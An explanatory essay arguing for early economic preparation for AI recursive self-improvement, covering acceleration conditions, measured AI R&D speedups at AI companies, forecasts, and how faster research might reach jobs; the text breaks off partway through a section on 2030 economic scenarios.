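# The case for preparing the economy early for recursive self-improvement in AI

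## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build their own successors without people directing each step. No AI system does this yet, although AI companies already use existing models for much of the work of building new ones. If the process happened and made AI progress much faster, it could affect jobs, wages and tax revenue, and governments often need years to set up programmes for people who lose work. Some economists and AI researchers therefore argue that economic preparation should begin before such systems exist, even if they look distant. The argument combines a forecast about technology with a claim about how slowly institutions act, and a person can accept either one and doubt the other.

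### A short history of the idea

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) quotes Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that once a machine could match people's abilities, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen, in a passage that Ord reprints in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

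The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" from 2001 onwards and may have coined it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he applied the term only to changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its score on some task. Yudkowsky and Good both had in mind something like a single machine redesigning itself. More recent writers tend to picture many AI systems that together design the next generation, which is closer to how AI companies now use their models.

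In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic builds and sells AI systems, so it has first-hand knowledge of the work and also a stake in how people see it. Ord uses the term far more loosely, for anything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fade. By his definition, recursive self-improvement began some years ago. The argument for early preparation uses the Institute's definition.

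### Why self-improvement need not accelerate

A technology can help to improve itself and still improve more and more slowly. For example, engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers. Suppose each generation of chips doubles performance and lets the design team work twice as fast, but each doubling takes three times as much design work as the last because the team has already found the easy gains. If the first generation takes a year, the next three take a year and a half, two years and three months, and nearly three and a half years. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the generations take twelve months, nine months, just under seven months and about five months. Progress speeds up only if the team's speed grows faster than the amount of work each doubling requires.

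Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn this into an exact condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress keeps speeding up even though outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stop growing. If A is the level of a technology and Ȧ is the amount it improves per year, the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when A rises by one per cent. The growth rate rises if this elasticity is above one, stays constant if it is exactly one (exponential growth), and falls if it is below one. In the slow version of the chip example, doubling A raises Ȧ by only a third, while in the fast version it multiplies Ȧ by about 2.7.

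For AI they take A to be algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level, and they add C for the capabilities of the resulting models. Their basic condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where each ε is an elasticity of the first quantity in the brackets with respect to the second. The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which may be a hindrance if the easy ones have gone. The product covers the loop through AI itself: more efficient algorithms give more capable models, and more capable models find further improvements. Because the two links multiply, a weak one drags down the whole loop. A shortage of computing power for experiments, for instance, could leave very able AI researchers with little to do.

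Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found elasticities well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Good therefore went too far in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if AI systems took over all of AI research, new ideas might still get harder to find. The condition can also be met while humans are still involved in the research.

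Writers sometimes go further and describe a singularity, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. The fast chip example reaches one in theory, because its ever-shorter generations add up to four years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. Ord shows that a singularity needs the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero, and expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers cannot shorten that time any further. The economic argument does not depend on a singularity, since a few years of unusually fast progress could be enough to catch a benefits office unprepared.

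Faster AI research may also have little effect on most of the economy for a while. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, the skills that help AI research itself, from broad capabilities, which produce value across the economy. Models could become much better at making training code run faster without becoming much better at managing a warehouse or settling an insurance claim. Faster progress in broad capabilities would affect the labour market, but the mathematics does not show that it must follow from faster progress in narrow ones.

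The term for the economic outcome is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced a close version of this definition for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with the agricultural revolution as a second yardstick. Under one of Karnofsky's more concrete tests, AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people. The definition depends on the AI's effects, however it was developed. Larger computers and ordinary human research might produce transformative AI without recursive self-improvement, and a self-improving system with only narrow capabilities might not be transformative.

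### What economic preparation includes

Economic preparation means measuring AI's effects, building the capacity to deliver help, and agreeing in advance on rules for when help starts. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework for the United States (2026) gives examples of each. Statistical agencies would track AI adoption and its effects on work faster and in more detail than they do now, and a small government unit would interpret the figures. States would replace the old computer systems behind unemployment insurance, which were overwhelmed by claims during the pandemic and took months to implement emergency benefit extensions. The advance rules are triggers, which start, enlarge or end a policy when an indicator crosses a stated level. Anthropic proposes the unemployment rate as the main indicator, with modest measures at around 5 per cent and larger income support at around 10 per cent.

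Much of this preparation involves no payments to anyone at first. A government can repair its payment system and write a trigger for benefits into law without declaring that mass unemployment is coming. If the trigger is never activated, those benefits cost nothing.

Making AI systems safe is a separate task from preparing the economy. Safety policy includes independent testing of models and legal power to block dangerous ones, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts these in a different framework from its economic proposals. Unemployment benefits do not make a dangerous model safer, and an AI system that did exactly what its owners wanted could still cause widespread displacement, the loss of jobs because a machine now does the work or nobody needs it any longer.

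Steering means using policy to influence the kinds of AI that companies develop, for example by favouring tools that assist workers over tools that replace them. It requires officials to judge technologies that do not exist yet, whereas preparation deals with the consequences of whatever AI arrives. The two can overlap. Anthropic's framework is mostly about income support and training, but if unemployment reached recession levels, the company would also back regulations and incentives that slow the displacement of workers, provided they bind every firm.

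### The four premises and the timing rule

Two spans of time carry most of the argument. Lead time runs from the decision that a policy is needed to the day it reaches people. Warning time runs from a signal clear enough to move governments to the arrival of large economic effects. With these terms the case for starting early comes down to four premises:

1. Recursive self-improvement has a real chance of arriving, with large economic effects, within the period for which governments plan.
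2. Warning time may be shorter than lead time.
3. Acting too late costs more than acting too early.
4. Governments can choose some useful measures now, while the uncertainty lasts.

"A real chance" is a much weaker claim than a prediction. In 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, while holding that very high uncertainty was the only defensible position. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, required even less. They had asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that the technology exists and work out what follows, and defended the exercise as the study of a "non-zero probability scenario". A non-zero probability seems enough to justify research, which is cheap, but it cannot justify an expensive programme, because nearly everything has a non-zero probability. How likely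 the event must be to justify preparing for it depends on what governments lose by being late and what they waste by being early, so the premise about chances cannot be settled without the one about costs.

If warning time were reliably long, the case for starting early would mostly disappear, since governments could watch for the signal and then act. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) recommended watching research breakthroughs, new products, use across the economy, and financial markets, and singled out the automation of AI research as a particularly important sign. Good monitoring can lengthen the warning, but only if somebody in government acts on what it shows. Korinek also recommended testing policies against several possible futures, which is one way to find measures that do not depend on predicting the right one.

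The premises imply that preparation should start no later than the arrival date minus the lead time. The arrival date is when large economic effects begin, which is some time after a laboratory first builds the system, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, also takes time.

Suppose that large job losses would begin in 2036 and that a new benefit programme takes six years from decision to first payment. The government would have to start work by 2030 for payments to begin on time. If it instead waits for a clear signal, and the signal comes in 2034, two years before the losses, the first payments go out in 2040, four years late. The delay equals the lead time (six years) minus the warning time (two years), so it would be the same if the job losses were due in 2056.

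A distant arrival date does delay the latest safe start, however. If everyone knew that the losses would come in 2056, nobody would need to begin before 2050. The case for beginning today rests on uncertainty about the date. A planner who thinks 2036 most likely, but sees a serious chance of 2032, has to start in 2026 to be ready for the earlier date. How much weight to give such early dates depends on odds and costs, which the rule does not settle.

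In the same example, if the government repairs its payment systems and passes the necessary law before the signal appears, the remaining lead time might fall from six years to two. It could then wait for the signal before paying anyone and still be on time.

### "We Must Act Now"

The most prominent public appeal for early preparation, "We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy", came out on 13 July 2026. Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, reports that he heads the company's work on the economics of transformative AI.

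The four-sentence statement described in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) makes three claims. The first is that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, with risks that include large-scale job displacement and opportunities that include major gains in living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now, by studying how such AI would affect the economy and by creating "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it towards complementing people.

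Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the warning by the day of its release, and that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The economists included Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn ...* also lists Jeff Dean of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Noam Brown of OpenAI. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. Other signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Niall Ferguson, who shares little of Krugman's politics.

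In the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may allow only a few years. He said nobody can improvise institutions in the middle of such a change, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This restates the premise about warning time and lead time. The statement itself contains no estimate of either and no particular policy.

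Axios attributed the broad agreement to wording that was "tight and vague", and the signatories did have different things in mind. Acemoglu, long a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, welcomed the statement as a call for steering, that is, for redirecting the technology. The economist Michael Spence stressed uncertainty about the size and timing of the effects. The demand for steering also drew the sharpest criticism, from John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution among others. The long list of names is therefore good evidence that eminent economists take rapid change seriously, but rather weak evidence that they agree on what governments should build first.

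The text refers to radically more powerful AI but never mentions recursive self-improvement. AI could become that powerful through bigger computers and human research alone, and a signatory may think self-improving systems are a remote prospect. Recursive self-improvement adds a specific reason to fear that the change could come faster than past trends suggest. Two months later, Cunningham and eight co-authors examined that possibility in the paper that sets out the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

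## How far AI has come towards improving itself

AI companies already see a feedback loop in which better algorithms give them more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. It remains uncertain whether each cycle brings a bigger gain than the one before.

### Measuring the strength of the loop

The basic condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes the response of new discoveries to the capabilities of AI models, which is hard to observe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add an intermediate quantity, research effort (R), which combines human researchers, AI agents and the computing power for experiments. More capable models increase research effort, and research effort produces discoveries, so the condition becomes

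ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, R) × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ its yearly improvement, C capability and each ε an elasticity. Subtracting ε(Ȧ, A) from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ, A) leaves three factors that must multiply to more than one:

[ε(Ȧ, R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The division works as long as ε(Ȧ, A) is below one, which means that past discoveries cannot sustain acceleration by themselves.

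The fraction in square brackets is the return to research, which is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that one per cent more research effort eventually brings, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The research response, ε(R, C), is the extra research effort that comes from more capable models. The capability response, ε(C, A), is the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

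Suppose algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Models become more capable, which increases research effort and leads to further gains in efficiency. If those further gains exceed 1 per cent, the next round is bigger than the last, but if they are less than 1 per cent, each round is smaller and the process fades.

### A rough calibration

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and chips at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year. The return to research is therefore roughly ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

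To estimate the capability response, the paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The paper defines capability, C, as e raised to the power of a model's score on the index. Historically, the score has risen by about 6.5 points whenever training compute, the computing power used to train a model, grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). If better algorithms have the same effect as extra training compute, the capability response is about 6.5.

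With these values, the research response must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.09 per point. Multiplying the three factors gives roughly 0.56, well short of one.

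The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and people's work is only one part of research effort, so the true research response may have been lower than 0.09. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.07, below the estimated response of 0.09. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, for which published estimates differ widely, and they describe the whole exercise as very rough.

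They also expect the research response to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over many models understates the effect of the latest ones. Companies' spending also suggests that the response is rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

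A second way to estimate the research response is to multiply the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI agents by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. By this method, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on agents for the response to reach 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the actual share.

### What could hold the loop back

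Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. If AI agents produced ten times as many ideas while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Nobody knows how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this from past prices and spending, but it was inconclusive.

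Many past algorithmic advances have helped mainly in very large training runs, so better algorithms might achieve little unless training compute keeps growing. Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from better data. For example, a developer can benefit only once from filtering out poor training text.

AI may also help with some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. Training would still need at least half the original computing power, however efficient that process became. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI also improves the other process.

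The need for human judgement could also slow progress. Anthropic found that when AI began to write most of its code, human review became the new bottleneck. People also choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. If AI cannot learn to make these choices well, human attention will limit how much research effort more capable models can add.

Better models could relieve some of the shortages by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this larger loop out of their calibration because it works more slowly. Local opposition can slow it further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

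### What the companies measure

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

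Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times as much code affects overall research output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

The fourfold estimate in the calibration comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

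People can also become faster without producing much more of value, because AI makes some minor tasks so quick that employees start doing work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) makes this point in its survey of technical workers, whose respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, made before Mythos Preview was announced, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

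Anthropic also runs tests that do not rely on its employees' impressions. In one, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI system, and the code must still pass correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the result does not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

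A longer test used an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

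To test research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher took a wrong turn. A model saw only the work up to that point and suggested the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the comparisons, against 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. These comparisons were easy to win because the researcher had made a mistake in every case. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

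In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, that it had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents now do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

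In November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents now complete, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They can also do some jobs that would take a person several days. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

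### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures describe the work that goes into AI research, but they don't show whether the models are improving faster. To find out, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the work, though it could use Anthropic's models free of charge.

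METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

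Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had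 several plausible interpretations.

Some of the acceleration may come from the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, rather than from AI doing research. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of these models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. The switch could partly explain the later speed-up in METR's comparison, because the earlier period includes models of both kinds.

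Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. The best models now finish many of the longest tasks that evaluators have prepared.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause must plausibly be AI and not additional computing power. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

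In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research but said the research was not yet twice as fast. METR also read a confidential version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from one of its main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the twofold threshold in July.

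Early in November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so the statement is partly a forecast. Doubling the pace of progress is also a less demanding test than self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing throughout.

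### Supplying new ideas

It is less clear whether AI can supply new research ideas as well as carry out other people's. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies whose findings differ. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, though high ratings do not show that an idea would work in practice. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found a range of weaknesses in AI's research, both in taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) and in execution.

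Such weaknesses are compatible with METR's findings, because a research team can move much faster if AI writes its code and runs its experiments, even if people still supply nearly all the original ideas. Full recursive self-improvement would require AI to supply the ideas too. Anthropic argues that AI's shortage of original ideas matters less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling up a known approach, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, AI could make research progress much faster for years without having a great idea. Anthropic also suggests that AI may acquire research taste later, just as it learned to explain why a joke is funny.

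### Whether the newer evidence changes the calibration

METR measured the overall pace of progress, but the calibration requires a measure of AI's effect on research effort. Cotra roughly estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for the overall pace to double. Progress depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

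Finding better algorithms takes both people and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, people must work four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because the required speedup is the square of the gain. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

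Suppose the gain rose from fourfold in March 2026 to tenfold in October. If models kept improving at their average pace since early 2025, they gained about six points on the index in those seven months. The research response over that period is then ln 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.15 per point, which is almost exactly the threshold. The original calculation gave 0.09.

Like the original calculation, this one treats a speed-up of people as a speed-up of the whole research effort. If experiments matter as much as people, both figures halve, to about 0.08 and 0.04. The newer evidence therefore suggests that the research response has risen by more than half, but not that it has clearly passed the threshold. Both inputs are uncertain, since the fourfold gain is an opinion from a survey and the tenfold gain comes from a simple model. Almost all of this analysis also comes from people at METR, so its parts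 are less independent than they may seem.

### Forecasts

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reported a pilot study of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). Participants estimated the probability that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

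About fifteen months later, METR estimated that progress at one company had already doubled in speed. METR used a different measure and estimated a doubling rather than a tripling, but the superforecasters' 8 per cent now looks low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

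More recent forecasts are about AI doing the research itself. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In November, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who quotes the forecast, considers it in line with the results of other methods.

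These forecasts come mostly from people who work at AI companies or follow them closely. They may know more than others, but they may also be more inclined to expect rapid change. Extending a trend also assumes that no bottleneck will interrupt it, which is disputed. Even if Clark's estimate were three times too high, the chance would still be 20 per cent by the end of 2028.

### Why the median date is the wrong number for a planner

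People often summarise a forecast by its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two forecasters with the same median can give very different chances of the event happening in the next few years. Suppose one is sure that recursive self-improvement will arrive between 2045 and 2065, with every year equally likely. That forecaster's median is 2055, and their chance of arrival by 2032 is zero.

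The other forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the feedback loop will become strong enough to bring recursive self-improvement by 2032. Otherwise, this forecaster expects a bottleneck to delay it until some time between 2040 and 2080. The median is also 2055. The present evidence can easily lead to a forecast like this, because the loop may be close to its threshold and nobody knows whether a bottleneck will stop it.

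A government deciding at the end of 2026 whether to start a programme with a six-year lead time needs to know how likely large economic effects are before 2033 or soon after. The median does not give that probability. For example, new evidence of a chip shortage could make the second forecaster's median ten years later and still leave a substantial chance of early arrival.

The planner also needs the probability of large effects on the economy, which is lower than the probability that AI can build its own successor. Suppose a planner accepts Clark's 60 per cent estimate for AI building its own successor, and assigns a 50 per cent chance that such a system would set off self-sustaining acceleration and a one-in-three chance that this would affect the wider economy within a few years. Multiplying these gives 10 per cent, to which the planner must add the chance that AI transforms the economy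 without improving itself. The one-in-three estimate is the least certain, because AI that excels at AI research may still lack the broad capabilities that most jobs require.

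## How faster AI research would reach jobs, and how much warning it would give

An AI system that speeds up AI research changes few jobs by itself. Its discoveries must first make models better at ordinary work. Companies must then turn those models into products, other firms must adopt the products, and managers must change whom they hire before wages and employment move much. Delays are possible at each step, and governments can look for signs of progress at each one.

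### Why research could race ahead of other work

AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Much of AI research can be checked this way, unlike much other work.

Suppose each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds 10 points to a model's score on both a test of AI research and a test of office work. With one tripling a year, both scores rise by 10 points a year. AI then begins to help with the research, and efficiency triples twice a year, so the research score rises by 20 points a year. But the developer has run out of good data on office work, so each tripling now adds only 4 points to the office-work score. That score rises by 8 points a year, more slowly than before the acceleration.

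Cunningham and colleagues express this by adding a term to the left side of their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The term measures how the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. In the example it is negative, because each tripling adds less than the last. If it is negative enough, the left side falls below one for broad capabilities even though the algorithms keep accelerating.

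They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could solve old mathematical puzzles and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. The gains might also spread to other areas. For example, a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help with almost any job.

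In growth theory, Trammell and Korinek draw a similar distinction in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*. They conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, and that automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it alone.

Observers can compare how fast models improve on programming with how fast they improve on tasks from ordinary jobs. Faster progress on both would be a much stronger warning than faster progress on programming alone.

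A more capable model also has to become a product. Safety testing, a shortage of chips or government restrictions can hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues think the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model is a reason to take political barriers more seriously. Outsiders can see release dates, prices and AI companies' revenue, but they may see no sign of a model that its developer uses only in-house.

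### Amdahl's law

A product that is excellent at most of a job may still speed up the whole job only modestly. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours, eight for the paperwork and two for inspecting the damage and talking to the customer. If AI makes the paperwork ten times as fast, the claim takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the paperwork took no time, the claim would still take two hours, so the speedup could never exceed fivefold.

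The slow step limits the gain in speed, but the insurer can still cut jobs. It now needs 72 per cent less labour for each claim, so it needs fewer people unless it handles many more claims.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI could do 95 per cent of the work he did there as a junior staffer in the 1990s, with senior people directing it. He thinks it cannot do the meetings, presidential briefings and congressional testimony that take up most of the chair's day. He estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it.

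Furman adds that another White House body, the National Economic Council, hires similar people but has them run meetings and build coalitions, so its junior staff are probably safer. Measures of how much of an occupation's work AI can do could easily miss this difference.

### Adoption by firms

Firms may take years to adopt a product that already works. In slides for a Bank of England talk, Korinek lists several temporary barriers, including knowledge that nobody has written down, lack of trust, and laws and regulations. Firms may also have to connect the product to old software and reorganise work around it.

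The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, and its survey is the main American source on adoption. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the start of 2026, and that they employed 32 per cent of workers.

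Surveys of individuals give still higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025, though many of them may use it without their employer having decided to adopt it. None of these figures measures how much work AI does. A firm, for example, counts as a user even if it applies AI to a single minor task.

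Firms in the Census survey also report their plans for the next six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that at the start of 2025 about 9 per cent planned to use AI by mid-year, and actual adoption matched. More than 20 per cent then expected to use it in the first half of 2026, but actual use had not passed 20 per cent by early May. Plans therefore seem to give roughly six months' notice of adoption, though with some error.

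### Scenarios for 2030

A firm that adopts AI may employ fewer people, or produce more with the same staff. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how different assumptions about this would affect the American economy.

The model treats the economy as a large set of tasks and divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, account for 62 per cent of workers and are the only ones directly exposed to AI. All other workers, from electricians to care assistants, are affected indirectly.

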